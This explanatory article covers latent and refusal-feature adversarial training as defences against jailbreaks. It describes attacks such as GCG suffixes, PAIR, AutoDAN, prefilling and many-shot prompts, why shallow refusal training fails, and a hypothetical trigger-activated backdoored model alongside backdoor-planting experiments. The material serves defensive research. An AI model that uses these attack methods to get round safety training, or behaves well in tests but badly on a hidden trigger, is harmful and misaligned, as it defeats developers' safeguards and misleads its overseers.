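# Latent adversarial training and refusal-feature adversarial training against jailbreaks

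## Jailbreaks, refusal training and adversarial training on inputs

Latent adversarial training (LAT) and refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) fine-tune a large language model to keep refusing harmful requests when a user tries a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful content its developers trained it to refuse. Both methods disturb the model's hidden activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and writing an answer, and train it to refuse despite the disturbance. LAT finds the disturbance by gradient search, while ReFAT removes a single direction in the activations that interpretability researchers had linked to refusal. Both grew out of adversarial training on the prompt itself, an older method that requires more computation.

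### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens (short words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary) and replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, the paper that introduced ReFAT, write the work of layer $l$ on token $x_i$ as

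$$h^{(l)}(x_i) = h^{(l-1)}(x_i) + a^{(l)}(x_i) + m^{(l)}(x_i)$$

Here $a$ is the output of the attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m$ is the output of a small network that processes each position separately. Each layer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a running total with one vector per token position.

After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens,

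$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Each factor depends on the tokens already written, so the first few words of an answer have a large influence on the rest.

### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, does little to stop it from answering harmful questions. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested two versions of Llama-2-7B on 330 harmful instructions in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). The pretrained version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and the chat version gave none.

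Fine-tuning makes the difference. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with model answers, include some harmful prompts whose model answer is a refusal, and adjust the weights to make all these answers more likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that a training mix with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

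Most developers then add preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns from these pairs to score answers, and the chat model learns to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the pairs. Nvidia's report on its open model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the pairs used for safety. For harmful prompts, the preferred answer was safe and the rejected one harmful. The team used jailbreak templates to produce some of the harmful answers. For harmless prompts, the rejected answer was a refusal. This was meant to counter over-refusal, the tendency of safety-trained models to refuse harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones.

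The adversarial methods from 2024 all use a plain refusal as the training target. Practice has since shifted somewhat: *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no decision about the request with a reward that penalizes unsafe output in proportion to its severity and otherwise increases with helpfulness.

### Why jailbreaks still work

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, in *Jailbroken* (2023), proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work, and papers still repeat them. The first is competing objectives: the same training teaches a model to refuse and to follow instructions, and a prompt can make these goals conflict, for instance by telling the model how its answer must begin. The second is mismatched generalization: pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned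 to refuse it.

Qi and colleagues found a more specific weakness in the opening words of the answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to their harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the pretrained model, which had no safety training, to open its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A model can thus look safe when almost nothing except its first few tokens has changed, and safety training seems to make this kind of change. When Qi and colleagues compared the token probabilities of chat and pretrained models along harmful answers, most of the difference was in the first few positions.

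In the reverse experiment, the researchers wrote the first few tokens of a harmful answer on the model's behalf, and the share of harmful completions rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. Their explanation is that training rarely includes this situation. People do not write training examples that start to help with a crime and then stop, and a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalized for what it would have written after a different opening. The Llama 2 and Gemma models they tested are now old, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow safety training as normal in current models.

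### The attacks in the test results

A handful of attacks recur in nearly all the published comparisons.

- **GCG** (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) searches, with the help of gradients, for a string of tokens that makes a compliant answer likely when it follows the request.
- **AutoPrompt** is an earlier token search of the same kind, with a different rule for choosing candidates.
- **PAIR** has a second language model rewrite the request again and again in the light of the target's replies.
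- **AutoDAN** starts from hand-written jailbreaks and evolves them with a genetic algorithm.
- **Prefilling** supplies the first words of the model's own answer.
- **Many-shot** jailbreaking fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying.
- **Human-written templates** are fixed texts, collected from the internet, into which the attacker inserts the request.

These attacks require different kinds of access to the model. GCG needs the model's weights, although its suffixes sometimes work on other models. PAIR needs only the model's replies. Prefilling needs control over how the answer starts, which anyone running an open model has.

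### Attack success rates, judges and benchmarks

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack yields a response that a judge rates harmful. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviors, write it for a behavior $b$, an attack $g$ and a target model $f$ as

$$\text{ASR}(b, g, f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i), b\big)$$

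where $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the prompts the attack produces, $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's answer, cut off after $T$ tokens, and the judge $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise.

The measured attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on the judge $c$. Early evaluations counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrases such as "I cannot". On hand-labeled answers, that method agreed with the human labels about 70% of the time, while the judge that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B agreed 93% of the time. Their judge counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success even if, for example, the code in it has errors, because they wanted to measure willingness rather than skill. They also found that changing the number of tokens the model was allowed to write could shift the ASR from phrase matching by up to 30%, and earlier papers had used different limits.

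StrongREJECT, the other judge in common use, grades answers with a prompted or fine-tuned language model. It is designed to avoid counting failed jailbreaks as successes, but it sometimes does so anyway. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) checked its verdicts by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the jailbreaks it counted as successes had failed.

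The choice of judge can greatly change the measured attack success rate (ASR). In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) scored two Llama models first by phrase matching and then with a language model as judge. The ASR rose from 16.8% to 17.2% for Llama-3-8B but fell from 40.8% to 18.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the drop came from the phrase list, which contained only straight apostrophes and so missed refusals with curly ones, including at least 49 from Llama-3.1-8B. The language-model judge has not been checked against human labels either. Two ASRs are comparable only if the same judge produced both, and even then, small differences should be treated with caution.

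A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so papers also report how the defense affects the model's general ability and how often it refuses safe prompts. MMLU tests ability with multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and in MT-Bench a strong language model grades answers to open-ended questions. XSTest measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench is a much larger, machine-written collection of such prompts.

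A model that refuses nearly everything in chat can keep a good MMLU score, because evaluators usually run MMLU without the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's turn from the model's.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Developers could respond to each new jailbreak by adding it to the refusal data. Adversarial training automates the search and builds it into the training loop: it trains the model on the worst disturbances an adversary can find within a set limit. The idea comes from image recognition, where tiny changes to the pixels can flip a classifier's answer. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give the standard objective:

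$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in T(x)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner step holds the weights $\theta$ fixed and searches the allowed set $T(x)$ for the disturbance $\delta$ that maximizes the loss $\mathcal{L}$. The outer step holds $\delta$ fixed and updates the weights to reduce the loss. Training alternates between the two steps, so the adversary always attacks the current model.

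For images, $T(x)$ is usually a ball of small radius $\epsilon$ around the original picture, and the correct label $y$ is the same throughout the ball. For language models, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) that the aim is to prevent harmful output whatever the prompt, so the perturbation need not preserve the prompt's meaning. In the inner step, the adversary therefore typically tries to make a particular harmful answer $\hat{y}$ likely, rather than pushing the model away from the right answer in any direction.

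The objective also averages over a fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Hu and colleagues blame this for much of the weakness that remains after adversarial training, such as compliance with harmful requests in the past tense or in another language.

### Why token search is slow

In input-space adversarial training, the adversary changes the prompt. If it can append $m$ tokens from a vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, there are $|\mathcal{V}|^m$ possible suffixes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a 20-token suffix, there are roughly $10^{90}$ possibilities.

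Gradients help less in finding attack prompts than in finding adversarial images. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and swapping one token for another is never a very small change. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps, then runs the model on the candidates to see which one lowers the loss, and repeats. Mazeika and colleagues reported that generating a single attack prompt against a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on one A100 GPU. That is too slow for a training loop that needs new attack prompts at every step.

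### R2D2

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which Mazeika and colleagues published together with HarmBench, avoids this by keeping a pool of half-finished attacks and improving a few of them at a time while the model trains, so it never starts the search afresh. Their main run started from the pretrained Mistral 7B and used the following procedure.

1. Set up a pool of 180 attack prompts, each paired with a target string $\hat{y}$ that begins a harmful answer.
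2. Draw 8 prompts from the pool and improve each with 5 steps of GCG against the current model.
3. Compute two losses on the improved prompts $x'$, and an ordinary supervised loss on harmless conversations.
4. Update the weights to reduce the sum of all three losses, and return the improved prompts to the pool.
5. Every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool, so that the attacks stay varied.

The run repeated steps 2 to 4 for 500 updates. The two losses on attack prompts are

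$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x'), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x')\big)$$

where $y$ is a fixed refusal. The toward loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely. The away loss falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely, which is exactly what the GCG adversary works against. LAT and several later methods reuse this pair of terms. The supervised loss on harmless conversations is there because without it a model can satisfy both terms by refusing everything.

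The results, from early 2024, were uneven. The table shows ASRs in percent from Mazeika and colleagues for the R2D2 model and two others. Zephyr 7B, like R2D2, descends from Mistral 7B, but it had no training to avoid harmful output. Llama 2 7B Chat had conventional safety training.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| AutoDAN | 75.0 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
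| Human-written templates | 66.0 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 | 9.3 |

R2D2 was far more robust than any other model in the comparison against GCG, the attack used in its own training loop. Against PAIR, which produces fluent English without strange suffixes, it did barely better than a model with no safety training. Llama 2 did better than R2D2 on every row except the first. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need several different kinds of attack.

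Xhonneux and colleagues later found a second problem. The R2D2 model had apparently learned to react to the grammar of its training prompts, most of which were blunt commands. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered a request for bomb-making instructions that began with "Could you please". This problem was barely visible in its MT-Bench score, which was 6.0 against 6.5 for a comparable Mistral model.

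### CAT

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method Xhonneux and colleagues proposed in May 2024, drops the requirement that the adversary's prompt consist of real tokens. The adversary leaves the tokens alone and adds a small vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each one, under the limit $\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon$. Embeddings are continuous, so gradient steps now work directly:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid E(x) + \delta)\big)$$

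Here $E(x)$ is the sequence of embeddings and $\alpha$ is the step size. Each step nudges the embeddings in the direction that makes the harmful answer $\hat{y}$ more likely. Ten steps were enough, with $\epsilon$ between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average size of an embedding. Each attack took so much less computation that CAT could compute a new one for every example and didn't need R2D2's pool.

The outer step then minimizes

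$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta) \;+\; \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid E(x)+\delta)$$

plus a loss on ordinary conversations. The first term is R2D2's toward loss. The away term has a different form, and the difference has practical consequences. R2D2's version levels off at zero once the harmful answer is very unlikely. The logarithm in CAT's version has no floor, so training could go on collecting reward for suppressing an answer that the model would never give anyway. Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-off values to both terms to prevent this. They had tried R2D2's form and got a considerably worse balance between robustness and usefulness. Sheshadri and colleagues nevertheless went back to it for LAT, and Hu and colleagues kept CAT's form but found that removing the cut-offs improved robustness, so nobody has settled which version is best.

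The paper also presents a variant, CAPO, that uses the same attack in a preference-training loss. That loss compares the model with its earlier version, which discourages it from drifting into constant refusal, so CAPO does not use the ordinary conversations.

In the 2024 tests, training on disturbed embeddings also protected models against real jailbreaks. This had not been obvious, because a disturbed embedding corresponds to no token a user could type, and a suffix attack adds tokens while CAT only shifts existing ones. On Zephyr 7B, PAIR succeeded against 10% of requests after CAT and 40% after R2D2, but it kept a high success rate against the CAT versions of Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The CAPO version of Phi-3-mini resisted GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR every time. Fine-tuning Gemma with the same loss but no attack did not make it more robust, which is good evidence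 that the gains come from the disturbance and not the extra refusal data. Each figure rests on only 40 requests, so the Zephyr comparison is 4 successes against 16, and a perfect score is compatible with a true ASR of several percent.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, later proved an upper bound on the error that a suffix attack can cause after training with perturbed embeddings. The bound shrinks as the perturbation allowed in training grows. The proof covers only simplified transformers that solve linear regression problems, so it helps explain why robustness transfers from embeddings to tokens but does not predict how much transfer to expect in a chat model.

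CAT perturbs the embeddings, which are the starting value of the residual stream, $h^{(0)}$. An adversary with access to the weights can use the same gradient step to add a vector at any later layer.

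## Latent adversarial training: perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a network's hidden activations instead of its prompt. It was first proposed to address a less familiar concern than jailbreaks, that a model might behave well in every test its developers can construct but badly in some situation they can't.

### From inputs nobody can write to hidden activations

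Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, uses an example from the researcher Paul Christiano to show how adversarial training can miss bad behavior. In the example, a model behaves badly only if its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored when Hubinger wrote. The model can easily recognize the factors, because checking them takes one multiplication. But an adversary would have to factor the number to write the triggering input, so training would never expose the problem. Someone might still publish the factors years later, and the model would then misbehave in use.

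Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task. It would only have to describe an input, for instance as "a prompt that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and a checker would judge whether the model behaves unacceptably in that situation. Hubinger turned this into a penalty for a model $M$, where the adversary picks the situation $s$:

$$L_M = P(s \text{ occurs in deployment}) \times P(M \text{ behaves unacceptably} \mid s)$$

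The adversary needs some restriction, because otherwise it could describe "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone" and any model would fail. Hubinger's first factor addresses this by giving far-fetched situations a low weight. But the scheme relied on a stronger version of the model to inspect the original and estimate both probabilities, so people could not readily run it.

In 2022 Adam Jermyn suggested a more practical relaxation, letting the adversary change the activations directly. The model in the RSA example must contain something like a switch that flips when the factors appear, and an adversary with access to the activations can flip it without factoring anything. But without limits, this adversary is too strong. If the goal is a model that never writes a certain word, the adversary can just push the last layer towards that word. Jermyn therefore wanted to keep it out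 of the last few layers, let it change perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and limit the size of each change. Later work on language models kept the size limit and mostly dropped the other two restrictions.

### Untargeted LAT

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues credited all three researchers and tried the idea on real networks. Researchers in image recognition had been perturbing hidden layers since at least 2018, mainly to make classifiers robust to small pixel changes with little computation. Casper and colleagues instead wanted to protect against failures that the developers had not foreseen and had no examples of.

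They split the network in two. The first part, $f$, turns an input $x$ into activations at a chosen layer, and the second part, $g$, turns those activations into an output. Untargeted LAT then solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This is the min-max problem of ordinary adversarial training, with $\delta$ applied to the activations instead of the input. The adversary is untargeted because it raises the loss on the right answer $y_i$ without aiming for a particular wrong one. Casper and colleagues also clipped the perturbed activations to the range that occurred naturally in the same batch, to keep the adversary from producing activations the network never uses.

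In each experiment, they first planted backdoors in a model by training it on corrupted data that tied certain behaviors to particular triggers. They then fine-tuned the model on clean data while applying adversarial perturbations to the input, adversarial perturbations to a hidden layer, or random perturbations to that same layer. By varying $\epsilon$, they plotted each method's robustness against its ordinary performance, and they compared the areas under the curves.

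The clearest results came from ImageNet photographs. LAT improved the area by 68% more than pixel perturbations did on 18 kinds of attack not used in training. The advantage was also 68% for backdoors triggered by a pasted patch, but only 1.5% when the trigger was a natural feature of the photograph. Training on pixel perturbations made most models less robust to the 18 attacks.

The text results were much weaker. In a classifier that detects descriptions of people being injured, LAT's advantage was 1.1% against human-written adversarial texts and 1.0% against backdoors. The third experiment taught Llama-2-7B-chat a mixture of desirable and undesirable text, then fine-tuned it on the desirable part alone to see what it would forget. LAT gave a better trade-off than input perturbations for forgetting harmful text on one of two datasets, and the methods were indistinguishable on the other.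 The backdoor results were also opposite on the two datasets, even though both contained the same eight backdoors. In some configurations, every kind of perturbation, including random noise, made the backdoors more persistent.

The baseline is one likely reason for the difference. In the text experiments, the "input" perturbations were applied to the embeddings, which are already continuous and inside the network, so LAT had less to add. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, but they suggested that an adversary that targets a specific harmful output might help against them.

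### Why train on activations that no prompt can produce?

An adversary that edits activations can reach states that no prompt produces. Robustness in those states has no value in itself, since a chatbot's users can only send text. Casper and colleagues argued that training against such an adversary is still useful because hidden layers represent concepts more compactly than text does. A failure that is hard to trigger with words may take only a small change to the activations.

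A simple inequality makes part of this precise. Suppose a user rewrites a harmful request $x$ as $x'$, and the activations of $x'$ lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of those of $x$. Then

$$\mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x')),\, y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, y\big)$$

because $f(x') - f(x)$ is one of the perturbations that the adversary was free to choose. If training makes the right-hand side small, the rewritten request fails too, and nobody had to think of it in advance.

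This guarantee is weaker than it looks. Gradient search may miss perturbations worse than the one it finds, and a long role-play prompt probably has activations far outside the ball. The inequality doesn't apply to suffix attacks such as GCG. In a chat model, each position takes in information only from earlier positions, so text added after a request doesn't change the activations at the request's own tokens. The suffix adds new positions, whereas training, as with CAT, shifts existing ones.

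So the protection must carry over for another reason. A good candidate is that training under perturbation makes the model less sensitive to changes in its context, whatever causes them. Fu and Wang's theory of CAT supports this explanation in a very simple setting. Each prompt consists of $N$ solved examples $(x_i, y_i)$, all generated by the same hidden rule $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, and a new question $x_q$. The model must work out the answer $w \cdot x_q$ from the examples. It has an embedding matrix $W$ and one attention layer, simplified to keep the algebra tractable. In training, the adversary may shift the embedding of each example by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, a different adversary, standing in for a jailbreak suffix, changes the last $M$ examples themselves by up to $\rho$ each.

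The trained model's answer contains the factor

$$\big(W A W^\top + \text{Tr}(\Lambda)\,\epsilon^2 I\big)^{-1}$$

where $A$ and $\Lambda$ depend only on how the examples are distributed and how many there are. This is the form of ridge regression, a standard method that adds a multiple of the identity matrix $I$ before inverting in order to keep a model's coefficients small. For a given $W$, a larger $\epsilon$ makes the whole factor smaller, and the answer then depends less on any one example. Changes to the embeddings and changes to the examples pass through the same factor, so training against one also dampens the other.

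From this solution Fu and Wang derive their bound on the error under attack:

$$\text{error} \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

Here $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. A longer or stronger attack raises the bound, and a larger training perturbation lowers it. However, the formulas also show that as $\epsilon$ grows without limit and $W$ stays fixed, the answer goes to zero regardless of the examples. The model can then no longer be misled, but it also no longer uses its context. The $O(1)$ term allows for the resulting error.

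To prove the theorem, Fu and Wang replace the true training loss with a simpler upper bound, fix the form of the starting weights, and let the test-time adversary alter examples in place, whereas a real suffix adds tokens. The singular values belong to the trained matrix, so they may change with $\epsilon$. The theorem covers only embeddings. A similar argument may well hold for LAT, since the layers above a perturbed hidden layer receive activations much as the whole network receives embeddings, but this is only an analogy.

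Fu and Wang also applied the theory by adding a penalty to CAT that keeps the singular values close together. On Llama-2-7B, the ASR of GCG fell from 23.6% to 15.6% with little loss of answer quality. On Vicuna-7B, the ASR rose from 12.6% to 16.4%, but a judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's 65% of the time, up from 37%. On Llama-3.1-8B, this preference rate fell from 46% to 30%. These runs are a poor test of the theory because $\epsilon$ was the same throughout, and those with the penalty also gave the adversarial loss a fifth of its usual weight, which could explain some of the differences.

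### Targeted LAT

Sheshadri and colleagues followed the suggestion to give the adversary a specific target. Their adversary tries to make the model give a particular harmful answer, and the model learns to refuse anyway. Each training example consists of a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat{y}$. Mistral-7B generated the requests, Llama-2-7B-chat generated the refusals, and Zephyr-7B, which has little or no safety training, generated the harmful answers.

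As before, $f$ computes the activations at the perturbed layer, one vector per token position, and $g$ computes the probabilities of the answer. The adversary minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P\big(\hat{y} \mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big) - \log\Big(1 - P\big(y \mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big)\Big), \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

The first term rewards it for making the harmful answer likely and the second for making the refusal unlikely. The model's own loss swaps the two answers:

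$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defense}} = -\log P\big(y \mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big) - \log\Big(1 - P\big(\hat{y} \mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big)\Big)$$

These are R2D2's toward and away terms, with a perturbed activation where R2D2 had an adversarial suffix.

A third loss protects ordinary behavior, and Sheshadri and colleagues tried two versions of it. For Llama-2, they used supervised training on UltraChat, a collection of harmless conversations. For Llama-3, they penalized the KL divergence between the new model and a frozen copy of the original on the same conversations. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so this version trains the model to keep answering as it did before, even where the UltraChat answer is different. They found that the KL version generally worked better, and they suspect that the UltraChat answers may be worse than what a capable model would write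 by itself.

The training loop for the jailbreak experiments runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of triples, and set up a separate perturbation at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of the model's 32.
2. Compute $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$ with all the perturbations in place, and move each of them a small step in the direction that reduces it.
3. If a perturbation has become longer than $\epsilon$, scale it back to length $\epsilon$. This is the "projection" in projected gradient descent.
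4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Hold the perturbations fixed, compute $\mathcal{L}_{\text{defense}}$, add the loss on harmless conversations (which the adversary never touches), and update the weights.

The perturbations combine, because a vector added at layer 8 changes the activations that reach layer 16, where the adversary adds another. Perturbing several layers usually gave better results than perturbing one, and the researchers adopted four evenly spaced layers as a rule of thumb.

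The adversary perturbs activations only at the prompt positions. The perturbation is optimized to elicit the harmful answer $\hat{y}$, while the weight update trains the model to produce the refusal $y$. A perturbation fitted to the words of $\hat{y}$ would not be meaningful at the same positions in $y$.

### A worked example

Suppose that a model's decision to refuse depends on an activation with only two components, $h = (0.4, 0.2)$. The earlier layers $f$ produce $h$. The rest of the model, $g$, multiplies it by the weights $w = (3, 4)$ to get a refusal logit, and converts the logit into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$:

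$$w \cdot h = 3(0.4) + 4(0.2) = 2, \qquad \sigma(2) = 0.88$$

Now give the adversary a perturbation of length 0.5. The logit falls fastest in the direction opposite to $w$, which has length 5, so the worst perturbation is

$$\delta = -0.5\,\frac{w}{\|w\|} = (-0.3,\, -0.4)$$

The activation becomes $(0.1, -0.2)$, the logit drops to $0.3 - 0.8 = -0.5$, and the probability of refusal falls to 0.38, so a model that would normally refuse now probably complies. For any $w$, $h$ and $\epsilon$, the worst-case logit is $w \cdot h - \epsilon\|w\|$. A single step is enough here because the logit is linear in $h$. In a real model, the best direction changes as $\delta$ changes, so the adversary takes several steps.

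The outer step holds $\delta$ fixed and reduces $-\log \sigma(w \cdot (h + \delta))$. With only two possible outcomes, the away term would just double this loss, so the example leaves it out. For a learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent gives

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(1 - 0.38)\,(h+\delta), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \eta\,(1-0.38)\,w$$

In a real model, the update changes $h$ indirectly, through the weights of $f$ that produce it. With $\eta = 0.1$, $w$ becomes about $(3.01, 3.99)$ and $h$ about $(0.59, 0.45)$. The logit without an attack rises to 3.55. The adversary then searches again, but its new worst perturbation lowers the logit only to 1.06, which leaves the probability of refusal at 0.74.

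Nearly all of the improvement comes from the change in $h$. The original $h$ has length 0.45 and the perturbation is longer, so if only $w$ could change, the adversary could always reverse the signal. Training could then do no better than shrink $w$ to zero, where the model refuses with probability 0.5. The choice of $\epsilon$ therefore matters a lot. The example also leaves out the loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model from refusing everything.

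### The jailbreak experiment

Sheshadri and colleagues compared four ways of fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat. Refusal training (RT) uses the toward and away losses with no adversary. R2D2 uses token suffixes. RT-EAT adds embedding perturbations to refusal training, as in CAT, and RT-EAT-LAT also adds the hidden-layer perturbations. On Llama-3-8B-instruct, they tested only RT and RT-EAT-LAT, including a version of RT-EAT-LAT with an untargeted adversary. They trained every version three times with different random seeds.

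The table gives the mean ASR in percent, with StrongREJECT as the judge. "Direct" means the harmful request is sent with no attack. The many-shot attack also includes a GCG suffix.

| Model | Direct | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B-chat** | 0.0 | 17.7 | 27.7 | 8.2 | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| RT | 2.2 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 11.1 | 21.0 | 10.2 |
| R2D2 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
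| RT-EAT | 0.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| RT-EAT-LAT | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| **Llama-3-8B-instruct** | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| RT | 0.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| RT-EAT-LAT, untargeted | 0.0 | 9.9 | 37.5 | 0.7 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| RT-EAT-LAT | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

RT-EAT-LAT matched or beat R2D2 on every attack except AutoPrompt, where it was 0.6 points worse, and it needed several hundred times fewer passes through the model. Refusal training without an adversary did little for Llama-2. Its ASR against GCG was 21.0%, higher than before training, but the three runs varied so much (a standard error of 10.4 points) that the increase may be due to chance. The same training helped Llama-3 considerably, except against PAIR.

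General ability fell slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama-2's MT-Bench score fell from 0.633 to 0.586 with RT-EAT-LAT and to 0.569 with R2D2. Llama-3's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and its MT-Bench score barely fell. Both models still answered at least 96% of a set of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written to resemble the harmful ones.

The researchers also looked for jailbreaks by hand. They found the Llama-3 model relatively hard to break, but a request framed as curiosity about a school history lesson jailbroke it. They released the model's weights so others could test it.

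### How much the hidden layers add

RT-EAT-LAT perturbs both the embeddings and the hidden layers, so its advantage over refusal training combines two effects. Only the Llama-2 comparison with RT-EAT, which perturbs just the embeddings, separates them. Perturbing the hidden layers as well adds very little according to the StrongREJECT scores. The attack success rate, averaged over the six columns, is 11.2% with refusal training alone, 1.7% with RT-EAT and 1.1% with RT-EAT-LAT.

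Sheshadri and colleagues rescored the same attacks with the HarmBench judge, which counted many more of them as successes. The next table shows both sets of scores, in percent with standard errors.

| Attack | RT-EAT, StrongREJECT | RT-EAT-LAT, StrongREJECT | RT-EAT, HarmBench | RT-EAT-LAT, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| PAIR | 3.0 ± 1.2 | 2.5 ± 0.6 | 17.7 ± 0.8 | 5.0 ± 0.2 |
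| Prefilling | 4.3 ± 2.1 | 2.9 ± 1.3 | 14.6 ± 9.5 | 12.2 ± 4.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.4 | 2.1 ± 0.0 | 2.1 ± 0.4 |
| GCG | 1.9 ± 0.3 | 0.7 ± 0.4 | 8.0 ± 1.3 | 1.8 ± 0.7 |
| Many-shot | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Mean | 1.7 | 1.1 | 7.2 | 3.6 |

Perturbing the hidden layers halves the remaining attack success rate (ASR) when HarmBench is the judge, mostly through a 12.7-point drop against PAIR. With StrongREJECT as the judge, the improvement against PAIR is only half a point, well within the noise. Both judges show a clear reduction against GCG.

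It is hard to say which judge is more accurate, because the HarmBench judge is lenient towards botched attempts and StrongREJECT produces false positives. When a success rate is only 2% or 3%, such mistakes could account for much of it, and for much of the gap between two methods. Three training runs per method also give only a rough idea of how much results vary between runs.

By both judges' verdicts, the embedding perturbations account for most of the gain. The mean ASR by the HarmBench verdicts was 30.4% after refusal training. Embedding perturbations lowered it by about 23 points, and hidden-layer perturbations lowered it by a further 4 at most. Adding hidden-layer perturbations to RT-EAT, which gives RT-EAT-LAT, also lowered the MT-Bench score from 0.622 to 0.586, a larger drop than the embedding perturbations had caused. MMLU scores and compliance with harmless requests rose slightly,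 but by no more than the variation between runs.

The table has no RT-EAT row for Llama-3, so the fall in its prefilling ASR from 13.5% after refusal training to 6.8% could come from perturbing the embeddings, the hidden layers or both.

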